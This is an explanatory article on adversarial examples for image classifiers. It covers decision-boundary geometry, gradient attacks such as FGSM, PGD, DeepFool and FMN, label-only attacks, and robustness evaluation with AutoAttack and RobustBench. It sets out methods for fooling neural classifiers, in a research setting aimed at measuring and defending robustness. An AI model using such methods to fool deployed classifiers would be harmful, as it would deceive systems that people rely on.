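# Adversarial Trajectories and Intermediate Adversarial Examples as a Guide to Decision Boundaries in Neural Classifiers

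## Classifiers, decision boundaries and attacks that move in steps

An image classifier gives a picture one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Small, deliberate changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make the prediction wrong. A picture altered this way is called an adversarial example. Most attacks, the programs that produce such examples, work in steps. They change the picture slightly, recompute the scores and repeat, which produces a trail of slightly different pictures. If the attack succeeds, the prediction changes where the trail crosses the classifier's decision boundary. No one can plot that whole boundary for a network with thousands of inputs, so the trail is useful evidence of where it lies, and it takes little computation to produce.

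### Scores, boundary and margin

Write f_1(x) to f_K(x) for the scores that a classifier with K classes assigns to an input x, and y for the correct class. The margin function is the correct class's score minus the highest of the others:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), over all classes j other than y

If a picture of a dog scores 6.1 for dog, 4.3 for horse and lower for every other class, then m = 6.1 − 4.3 = 1.8. The value of m is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

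The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) constructs it from the surfaces on which f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0 for each pair of classes i and j. Ten classes give 45 such surfaces. A surface is part of the decision boundary only where its two classes outscore the other eight, because elsewhere crossing it doesn't change the prediction. The margin function m is zero where the boundary borders the correct class. Inputs at which two wrong classes tie for the highest score are also on the boundary, but m is negative there.

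The margin of an example (as opposed to the margin function) is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary, which depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel value, regardless of how many other values change.

Both distances have exact formulas when the boundary is flat. For two classes and m(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight per pixel value, the L2 margin is |m(x)| divided by the L2 length of w, and the L∞ margin is |m(x)| divided by the sum of the absolute weights. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values. If all the weights are equally large and pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 margin of 1 corresponds to an L∞ margin of about 0.018, which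 is less than 5 of the 255 steps in a pixel's brightness. Such small changes are enough to reach the boundary because all 3,072 of them push the score in the same direction.

The margin function m is easy to confuse with the margin, which is the distance to the boundary. Doubling every score doubles m but doesn't move the boundary, so the margin stays the same.

Deep networks have curved boundaries, and no formula gives the distance from an image to the closest boundary point. Paiton and colleagues call the exact problem infeasible and approximate it with an attack. Their distances are upper bounds, because the attack may miss a closer boundary point. On 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the closest boundary point, then for the closest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next.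 An attack path therefore reaches one of many nearby places on the boundary, so a single path gives limited evidence about the boundary. The researchers also found that adversarial training, which feeds attacked images back into training, moves the boundary away from the images and flattens it, and that the training method mattered much more than the architecture.

A computed boundary also has a slight thickness. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, placed inputs exactly on a flat boundary and varied only the order in which the processor added up the terms. The result should have been zero but differed from it by up to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A difference this small can flip the prediction for an input on the boundary, but it is negligible compared with the step size of a typical attack on images.

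### One step and many steps

The perturbation budget ε limits how much an attack may change an image, measured in a stated norm. Without a limit, the attack could replace the whole image. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in L∞, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, spends the whole budget at once:

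x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

Here ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It is usually the cross-entropy, which grows as the correct class's probability falls. The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The attack uses this gradient to adjust the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other L∞ change of that size could raise it more. When the loss is curved, the gradient at the starting image poorly predicts the loss farther away within the budget, so a single step can miss adversarial examples.

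Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes smaller steps and measures the gradient afresh at each one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the rule in its usual L∞ form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size α is a fraction of the budget ε. Durgule uses a step size of ε/4 and 20 steps, a setting called PGD-20, so four steps in the same direction move a pixel value from its original level to the limit. Π is the projection, which returns the picture to the permitted region after each step. For L∞, it clips each pixel value to within ε of its original and to the valid brightness range. Attacks under an L2 budget follow the gradient's direction without taking signs, and scale down the total change when its length exceeds the budget.

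Many versions of PGD start from a random point within the budget around the clean picture, and different starts give different paths. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (2018) describes an experiment in which Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at distinct maxima of the loss, but the loss values were similar. The final loss is therefore fairly repeatable, but the path and the place where it meets the boundary may differ between runs. Durgule uses three starts per image and keeps the worst outcome when measuring robustness, but records a single start when studying a path.

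### The attack path and its vocabulary

The attack path, or adversarial trajectory, is the sequence of inputs from the clean picture to the last one the attack produces, called the endpoint. An intermediate example is any input between the two, whether or not the classifier already gets it wrong. The crossing point is where the prediction first changes. In practice, researchers use the first step with a wrong prediction, or locate the crossing more precisely by repeatedly halving the gap between that step and the one before.

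Suppose the margin function along a five-step path is 1.8 at the clean picture, then 1.1, 0.3, −0.6, −1.9 and −2.7. The path crosses the boundary between the second and third steps, and the third step serves as the crossing point. Steps one to four are intermediate examples, though the classifier still labels the first two correctly. The attack continues after the third step because its update rule uses the loss, not the prediction. PGD keeps trying to increase the loss until it runs out of steps, so its endpoint can lie far inside another class's region. Against a robust model, the path may never cross the boundary.

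In this literature, "intermediate" often refers to a network's hidden layers rather than to points along an attack's path. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) and *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) both use the word that way. The term "adversarial" is also inaccurate for points before the path crosses the decision boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, require an adversarial example to be a valid input, stay within the budget and receive a wrong prediction, and these points are still classified correctly. "Progressively adversarial" describes them more accurately, since the loss tends to rise along the path well before the prediction changes.

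### Training on the endpoint

Adversarial training teaches a model on attacked inputs that keep their correct labels. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, state the standard objective as a minimum over a maximum. In slightly simplified notation, with θ for the network's weights and n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ; θ), yᵢ) : ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

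The inner maximization finds the input x̃ᵢ within the budget that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those inputs. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so for each batch, training runs PGD for a fixed number of steps against the current weights, then updates the weights on the resulting inputs.

Standard practice keeps only the endpoint because the attack aims for the highest loss, and the last step usually comes closest to it. But a ten-step attack computes ten gradients per image to produce one training example, and the other points are discarded. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) calls these points "intermediate adversarial examples" and describes them as unused while the final version is being computed. On three undefended classifiers,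 the attack's effect levelled off after about five iterations, although the attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, ran for 30. The paper therefore considers much of each path already usable as adversarial data.

Adversarial training can save computation by using only FGSM, but this risks catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. It can also save computation by stopping PGD early, near the point where the prediction changes, as Zhang and colleagues do.

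### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. Naming the attack is essential because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack may lower the measured value.

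Gradient masking is a well-known way for that limit to mislead. PGD uses the gradient to choose its direction. If a defence makes the scores jump in steps, or flattens the loss around each picture, the gradient is zero or useless, and PGD moves in unhelpful directions or not at all. The measured accuracy is then high, although the boundary may be as close as before. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, faced this problem with his own defence, which makes a discrete choice of class partway through its computation. He warned that an ordinary evaluation would give a false sense of security, and instead attacked the model through substitute models with usable gradients.

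Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in the same 2020 paper to make such errors less likely. It combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences, whose gradient does not vanish when a very confident model makes the cross-entropy gradient almost zero. The third attack looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. AutoAttack also needs no tuning by the evaluator, which removes the risk of testing one's own defence with badly chosen settings, whether deliberately or by accident.

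PGD can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 model with 51.31% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at a budget of 8/255. Papers still report PGD results, but usually alongside AutoAttack results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports both and calls AutoAttack the evaluation that researchers widely consider most reliable.

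AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this field, therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has established for each model. The paper behind the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are built for one particular defence, and these have changed the order at the top. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside a trained network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that works around the add-on's awkward gradients lowers this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the unmodified network by Bartoldson and colleagues.

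Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based only on the AutoAttack figure. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, claim 74.97% for a large vision transformer, a different type of network, but they measured this themselves and RobustBench does not list the model. The best models therefore reach about 73 to 75%, while the 98 robust models that Bunzel examined average 53.44%.

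| Model, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in L∞ | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no defence | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training, Madry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Early-stopped PGD, Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
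| MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 with add-on | 93.60% | 75.28% (73.10% under an adaptive attack) |
| Wu and colleagues | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The rise in robust accuracy from the 50s to the 70s is largely due to scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a much larger network with 300 million additional synthetic images, and Wu and colleagues also used generated images. Most experiments on attack paths use smaller networks and no such data. A fairer reference for them is the 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack that *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports for a PreActResNet-18, a small network common in this research, trained with ordinary ten-step PGD.

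## Locating the boundary along a single attack path

Researchers can use the point where an attack path crosses the decision boundary to estimate how far the boundary is from the original input in the direction the attack took, which way the boundary faces, how sharply it bends, and how abruptly the prediction changes there.

Let a classifier with two inputs have the margin function m(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, so that w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The input x = (3, 2) is on the correct side of the boundary, since m = 9 + 8 − 5 = 12. An attack with sign steps of 0.5 and no limit on the total perturbation lowers both inputs by 0.5 at each step, which reduces m by 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5.

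| Step | Input | Margin function | L∞ distance from x | L2 distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 2) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (2.5, 1.5) | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 5 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 3.43 (interpolated) | (1.29, 0.29) | 0 | 1.71 | 2.42 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | −2 | 2.0 | 2.83 |

### The crossing point

The prediction first changes at step 4. Taking that step as the crossing point puts the boundary at an L∞ distance of 2.0, about 17% too far. The error can be as large as one step, which matters when the path has only ten or twenty steps. The step count is enough for some purposes, and researchers often use the number of steps to failure to compare models.

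Interpolation removes most of the error. If the last correct step is k, the estimated crossing is at

k + m(xₖ) / (m(xₖ) − m(xₖ₊₁))

which here gives 3 + 1.5/3.5 = 3.43 steps. Multiplied by the step size, that is 1.714, or 12/7. The exact formula for a flat boundary gives the same L∞ margin, 12/(3 + 4), so for this classifier the path recovers it.

Interpolation is exact here only because m falls in a straight line. In a deep network it doesn't, so bisection is safer. Halfway between steps 3 and 4, m is −0.25, so a crossing lies in the first half of the gap. At 3.25 steps m is 0.625, at 3.375 it is 0.19, and at 3.4375 it is −0.03. After these four evaluations, we know the crossing lies between 3.375 and 3.4375, an interval of a sixteenth of a step. Each evaluation needs one forward pass and no gradient, so even ten halvings, which narrow the interval to about a thousandth of a step, add little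 computation to the attack.

Bisection works because the scores of an ordinary network change continuously with the input. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) uses this argument for the last stage of its attack, FAB. One class leads at the original image and another at the adversarial one, so the two scores must be equal somewhere on the line between them. The search interpolates between the two images, checks the label at the new point, replaces the endpoint that has the same label, and repeats this three times. The line may cross the boundary more than once. If the prediction goes from right to wrong, back to right and then to wrong again between two steps, bisection finds one of the three crossings, not necessarily the first.

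Croce and Hein search the straight line back to the original image, whereas bisection between two consecutive steps stays on the attack path. In the linear example, the path is a straight line from x, so both searches find the same point. If the path bends, they can find different points. Bisection between steps locates where the attack crossed the boundary, but the search back to the original is better for estimating distance because it always ends closer to the original than the adversarial point it started from.

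The rounding error that Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured limits both. Halving a 2/255 step ten times leaves an uncertainty of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per pixel value, which is far larger than the error they found in double-precision arithmetic. But the error grows at the lower precisions that most networks use, and with many more halvings, the processor's rounding will eventually determine where the boundary appears to be.

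### Direction and curvature

The gradient of the margin function at the crossing point, ∇m, is at right angles to the boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation there. This is because m stays at zero along the boundary and therefore has no slope in those directions. The gradient points towards the correct class. In the example it is (3, 4) everywhere.

PGD usually follows the cross-entropy loss instead of m. The gradient of that loss is −∇f_y plus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' score gradients. At a crossing where two classes share nearly all the probability, each has about one half, so the gradient is approximately −½∇m. The attack's direction, before it takes signs, is then nearly perpendicular to the boundary. Where more than two classes have appreciable probability, the direction also depends on the other classes' gradients, and ∇m has to be computed separately.

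The direction also lets us check the distance. At the boundary point nearest to x in L2, the line from x must meet the boundary at a right angle; otherwise, moving slightly along the boundary would shorten the line. In the example, the path runs in the direction (−1, −1) and the gradient is (3, 4), so the path is 8 degrees off a right angle with the boundary and the crossing is not the nearest point. The nearest point is (1.56, 0.08), at a distance of 12/5 = 2.4, compared with 2.42 for the crossing.

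Curvature is the rate at which the gradient's direction turns as one moves along the boundary. For two nearby boundary points z and z′,

κ ≈ (angle between ∇m(z) and ∇m(z′), in radians) / ‖z − z′‖₂

The curvature is zero for a flat boundary and 0.1 for a circular boundary of radius 10. Measuring it requires two boundary points, but a path normally crosses the boundary only once. A second point can be found by moving a short distance from the crossing, at right angles to ∇m, and bisecting back to the boundary. The result applies only to that direction, and the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier can bend differently in each of 3,071 directions. Comparing gradients at successive steps of the attack takes less computation, but it mixes the curvature of the boundary with changes in the scores on either side.

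For many networks, z and z′ should not be too close together. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) work with ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions and is linear inside each one. Its decision boundary consists of flat pieces joined at folds, so the curvature is zero within a piece and undefined at a fold. A curvature estimate is therefore informative only if it averages over a distance that spans several pieces.

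Curvature determines whether a right-angled crossing is the closest nearby boundary point to x. Suppose the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle at distance d, and the boundary bends towards x with curvature κ. Moving a small distance s sideways along the boundary changes the squared distance from d² to approximately d² + s²(1 − κd). Neighbouring points are therefore farther from x if κd is less than 1, but some are closer if κd is greater than 1, because the boundary then curves around x more tightly than a sphere of radius d. For example, if d = 2.4 and the boundary's radius of curvature is 2, then κd = 1.2 and the crossing is not the closest point.

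### The width of the transition

Two classifiers can have the same boundary and still differ in how suddenly the prediction changes there. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure this with a quantity that they call boundary thickness. They take a straight segment from an input x_r, which the classifier assigns to class i, to an input x_s, which it assigns to class j. Let g(x) be the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. The thickness is the length of the part of the segment on which g lies between two chosen values α and β, averaged over many segments:

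Θ = E [ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{ α < g(x(t)) < β } dt ], where x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s

The term 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, so the integral is the fraction of the segment inside the transition. In the main experiments, α = 0 and β = 0.75, so the measured stretch runs from the boundary to where class i leads by 75 percentage points (87.5% against 12.5% if there are only two classes).

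For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary's thickness has a closed form. The probability of the correct class is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so a lead of 0.75 corresponds to m = ln 7, about 1.95. The L2 length of w is 5, so the thickness in this example is ln 7 / 5 ≈ 0.39. The attack crosses that zone in little more than half a step. Step 3 falls inside it, but with a slightly different starting point, every step could have fallen outside. This is one reason to sample the line finely instead of relying on the attack's own steps.

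Yang and colleagues average over 320 segments, with 128 evenly spaced points on each. Each segment runs from a training image to an adversarial example made by a 20-step L2 version of PGD aimed at a random class. Joining pairs of training images from different classes takes less computation and gave the same ranking of training methods, but the values were much larger because such a line usually meets the boundary at a slant, so a longer stretch of it lies in the transition. This method can also miss repeated crossings, because when the prediction flips back and forth along a line, the total length in transition can stay the same while the distance to the nearest flip shrinks. A segment that ends at an adversarial example avoids this problem because the example tends to lie just past the nearest flip.

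On CIFAR-10, networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had thicker boundaries than networks with ordinary training, and networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had thinner ones. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries tended to have higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test. The margin didn't separate the better models from the worse, but Yang and colleagues could only approximate it along an attack's direction, which may partly explain this result.

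Unlike the margin, thickness depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling w and b in the example halves the thickness to 0.19. So a thick boundary can't by itself make a classifier robust. Mixup thickened the boundary, but a ResNet-18 trained with it had only 2.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255. A variant that also blends in images of pure noise thickened the boundary further and reached 11.7%. Thickness is better treated as a description of the crossing and reported alongside the distance.

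### Why a crossing gives only an upper bound on the margin

The point where an attack path crosses the boundary may not be the boundary point closest to the clean image, so its distance from that image is at least the margin. In a deep network, the distance is usually larger than the margin, for reasons that the linear example and a small curved example can show.

Sign steps suit L∞ distances but not L2 distances. For a flat boundary with weights w in d dimensions, the L2 length of a sign path exceeds the L2 margin by a factor of √d · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁. With weights of 3 and 4, the factor is 1.01. If an image classifier's many weights followed a bell curve centered on zero, it would be about 1.25. The factor is largest when one weight dominates the others. An L2 distance measured from an L∞ attack can therefore be well above the L2 margin even when the boundary is flat.

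Projection bends the path. Once a pixel value reaches its limit, projection keeps it there, and later steps change only the values that are still free. The path then follows the edge of the permitted region and crosses the decision boundary where that edge meets it. A crossing at step 10 is therefore not 10 step lengths from the starting input. A path that never crosses the boundary also doesn't prove that the margin exceeds ε.

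Random starts shift the whole path. If the attack on the linear example begins at (3.5, 1.5) instead of (3, 2), m starts at 11.5 and the path crosses the boundary after 3.29 steps, sooner than before. But the crossing is now at (1.86, −0.14), which is 2.14 from the clean input in L∞ instead of 1.71. The distance must therefore be measured from the clean input, wherever the attack starts.

The most serious errors arise when the scores are not linear, because the gradient at the starting point shows where m falls fastest at that point, and the nearest boundary may lie elsewhere. Take a single input t with margin function

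m(t) = (t + 1)(3 − t)e^(−t)

The prediction is correct between t = −1 and t = 3. The clean input is at t = 0, so the nearest boundary is at t = −1. But the slope of m at 0 is −1, so an attack that lowers m moves right and crosses at t = 3, three times as far away. Bisection would locate that crossing to any precision without revealing the nearer one. An attack that started at a random point to the left of m's peak, at about t = −0.24, would reach the nearer boundary. This is why researchers run attacks from several random starts and keep the shortest distance they find.

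Extra runs can tighten the upper bound, but a lower bound requires a formal proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance. Croce and Hein note that finding the smallest adversarial change is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

### How different attacks travel

PGD continues past the boundary, so its path gives one boundary point (apart from any accidental recrossing) and values of m beyond it that show how far the attack goes into the wrong class. Other attacks stop at the boundary or stay near it because they minimize the size of the change instead of maximizing the loss.

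DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, treats the classifier as linear at the current point and jumps to where the boundary would then be. For two classes the rule is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − m(xᵢ) · ∇m(xᵢ) / ‖∇m(xᵢ)‖₂²

In the linear example, one jump goes from (3, 2) to (3, 2) − (12/25) · (3, 4) = (1.56, 0.08), the exact nearest point on the boundary. The L∞ version moves each input by |m| / ‖∇m‖₁, here 12/7, against the sign of its gradient. With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class and jumps towards the closest, which need not be the class with the second-highest score. It repeats the jump until the label changes, then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the point is past the boundary.

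The number of jumps roughly indicates how far from linear the classifier is on the way to the boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, compared with 12% for FGSM. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest change. It fails to do so in the curved example. At t = 0, m is 3 and the slope is −1, so the method jumps to t = 3. There m is exactly zero, as the linear approximation predicts, but this boundary point is three times as far away as the nearest one.

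DeepFool also has no step that moves back towards the original image. Each jump starts from the current point, so after several jumps the path may have drifted sideways from the original. To correct for this, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto its own linear estimate of the boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. The weight on the original grows as the current point gets farther from the estimated boundary, up to a fixed limit. Whenever the new point is adversarial, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. The resulting points lie on and around the boundary and tend to get closer to the original.

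Minimum-norm attacks can reach a similar result by changing the budget as they go. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) introduces DDN, which keeps its point on a sphere around the original image. DDN multiplies the sphere's radius by 1 + γ if the label is still right and by 1 − γ if it is wrong. Between changes of radius, gradient steps move the point around the sphere. Once the point is where the sphere just touches the boundary, the gradient is in line with the displacement from the original and no longer changes its direction. This alignment is the right-angle condition from the linear example, found automatically. The attack then crosses back and forth over the boundary, and each pair of crossings multiplies the radius by 1 − γ². The alignment shows a local minimum of distance at best, since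 another part of the boundary may be closer.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to other norms with an attack called FMN, which uses the margin function m as its loss. Until it first crosses the boundary, FMN sets the budget to the current distance plus m / ‖∇m‖, measuring the gradient in the L2 norm for an L2 attack and in the L1 norm for an L∞ attack. In the linear example, this gives budgets of 2.4 for L2 and 12/7 for L∞ at the first step. After the first crossing, FMN changes the budget by small, steadily decreasing percentages, so the point oscillates across the boundary while moving along it to get closer to the original input. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes the same two-stage strategy in geometric terms, as reaching the boundary quickly and then moving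 along it as a surface while reducing the distance.

These attacks are more useful than PGD for studying the boundary. One run estimates the distance to the boundary, which can be compared with any perturbation budget, whereas PGD only tests whether it can find an adversarial example within a budget fixed in advance. The run also produces many points close to the boundary, which can be used to measure how the boundary's direction changes.

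#### Probing with labels alone

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, not gradients or scores. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts far from the original image, typically at random noise that the classifier already assigns to another class. At each step, it tries a random sideways move that leaves the distance to the original unchanged. If the result is still adversarial, it tries a small move towards the original. It keeps only moves that stay on the adversarial side of the boundary, and stops when it can get no closer.

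The success rate of the sideways moves indicates how flat the boundary is nearby. Beside a flat boundary, about half of all small random moves land on each side. If many fewer than half stay adversarial, the boundary bends noticeably over that distance, and the attack shortens its moves. The move length at which about half succeed therefore roughly indicates how far the boundary stays flat. Brendel and colleagues report that the boundary typically becomes flatter as the attack approaches the original image. This supports local linear estimates near the end of a search, although the observation came from tuning an attack rather than systematically measuring curvature.

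The Boundary Attack found distances close to those of gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, its median squared L2 change per pixel value was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ for DeepFool and 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The latter is a slower gradient method that balances the size of the change against the strength of the wrong prediction. On MNIST, it found smaller changes than the Boundary Attack did.

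HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses labels to estimate the boundary's direction. It bisects to a boundary point, tries many small random moves from there, reverses the ones that don't give an adversarial result, and averages them all. The components along the boundary cancel out, so the average points across it. In the linear example, the average would converge on a direction parallel to (3, 4). The attack then steps in that direction and bisects back towards the original input. Bisecting along many directions takes many queries. *ADBA* (2024) uses fewer by comparing directions at an approximate boundary distance instead of locating the boundary exactly along each one.

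#### Solving for the boundary region by region

The gradient-free attack of Croce and colleagues relies on a ReLU network being exactly linear within each region. Finding the closest boundary point inside one region is therefore a convex problem, which standard methods can solve to the global optimum within that region. There are too many regions to check them all, so the attack samples them. It starts from training images of other classes, bisects from each towards the target image to find a first boundary point, and solves the problem in the region around that point. It then picks a random point near the best solution so far, with a bias towards the target, and solves the problem again in that point's region. It checks 400 or 500 regions from each start.

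Almost every intermediate solution lies on the decision boundary, because the closest adversarial point in a region is normally one where two classes tie. The attack's path therefore follows the boundary from an image of another class to the neighbourhood of the target. Many images on this path look clearly like one class to a person, although the network gives two classes equal probability. Some single regions were also large enough to contain two boundary images that look visibly different, so the boundary can stay flat over perceptible changes.

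The attack also shows how loose the other attacks' upper bounds can be. Under an L2 budget, Croce and colleagues attacked models that had been adversarially trained against L∞ changes, using 500 test images per model.

| Attack | Robust accuracy, MNIST model, L2 budget 2.0 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 model, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 81.2% | 48.8% |
| PGD, 10,000 random starts | 53.6% | 48.4% |
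| Carlini and Wagner, 100,000 iterations | 64.4% | 48.4% |
| DeepFool | 91.8% | 53.0% |
| Region-by-region attack | 3.2% | 48.8% |

On the MNIST model, every gradient attack missed boundary crossings that existed for most of the images, and using 10,000 random starts did not fix this. On the CIFAR-10 model, four of the five attacks agreed to within half a percentage point. This agreement makes a large shared error less likely but doesn't rule it out. The PGD and Carlini and Wagner figures for MNIST were also within about 11 points of each other, yet both were more than 50 points too high. The region-by-region attack gives the better bound, but on an undefended CIFAR-10 model it took 150 hours for 500 images, while DeepFool took less than a minute.

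## What attack paths show when models are compared

Researchers can run the same attack on the same images against several models and compare the paths. The differences show how the boundary depends on training and can reveal whether one model is a copy of another. The attack settings have to match, because the loss along a path and the number of steps needed to cross the boundary depend on the budget and step size.

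### Loss, gradient alignment and steps to failure

Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images in ten classes. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with PGD-20, at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The loss for the adversarially trained versions weighted clean and attacked images equally.

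| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each model, Durgule then took 3,000 test images that the model classified correctly, ran PGD-20 once on each, and recorded three quantities along the path. The published curves are for a budget of 0.1.

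The first quantity, cross-entropy loss, climbed steeply on the ordinary model. It rose slowly on the two adversarially trained models, where it ended at similar averages, 0.388 and 0.440.

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at successive steps. It is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction and 0 if it turns through a right angle. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the ε = 0.1 model and 0.198 for the ε = 0.2 model, corresponding to turns of about 41 and 79 degrees. Alignment for the ε = 0.2 model rose gradually over the later steps.

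The models also differed in how many attack steps it took to make them fail. The ordinary model's failures clustered at the first step, while those of the ε = 0.1 model were spread over many steps. Many attack paths against the ε = 0.2 model never crossed the decision boundary.

Durgule concludes that loss curves and gradient alignment do not reliably indicate how robust a model is, whereas steps to failure clearly separates the models. To support the claim about loss, Durgule contrasts two models' similar loss curves with their very different robust accuracies, 8.35% and 68.24%. But the curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1 and the accuracies from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the models score 72.98% and 75.26%, so their loss curves should be similar, and the similarity is weak evidence that loss can't distinguish models by robustness.

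The models would probably differ clearly in loss at the larger budget. When a prediction is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. At ε = 0.2, the ε = 0.1 model ends up misclassifying about 90% of the images it first classifies correctly. If a single run of PGD does about as well as the three restarts used for the accuracy figures, the average final loss must be above 0.6, and it is probably much higher because PGD keeps raising the loss after an image crosses the decision boundary. Durgule also recorded paths at ε = 0.2 but does not show them.

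The same check weakens the claim about steps to failure. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy at ε = 0.1 shows that about 85% of the images the ε = 0.1 model initially classifies correctly are still correct after the attack, compared with 89% for the other adversarially trained model. Most paths therefore never cross either model's boundary, and the spread-out failures of the ε = 0.1 model can involve only about 15% of these images. Steps to failure clearly separates the ordinary model from the other two, but the loss also separates them clearly.

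The finding on gradient alignment is better supported. Two models with nearly equal robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 had very different alignment at that budget, so alignment is a poor guide to robust accuracy. The paper's abstract calls the two models' alignment patterns similar, but its own figures contradict this. The evidence is still limited to one pair of small networks on one easy dataset, in a single-author study without an AutoAttack evaluation.

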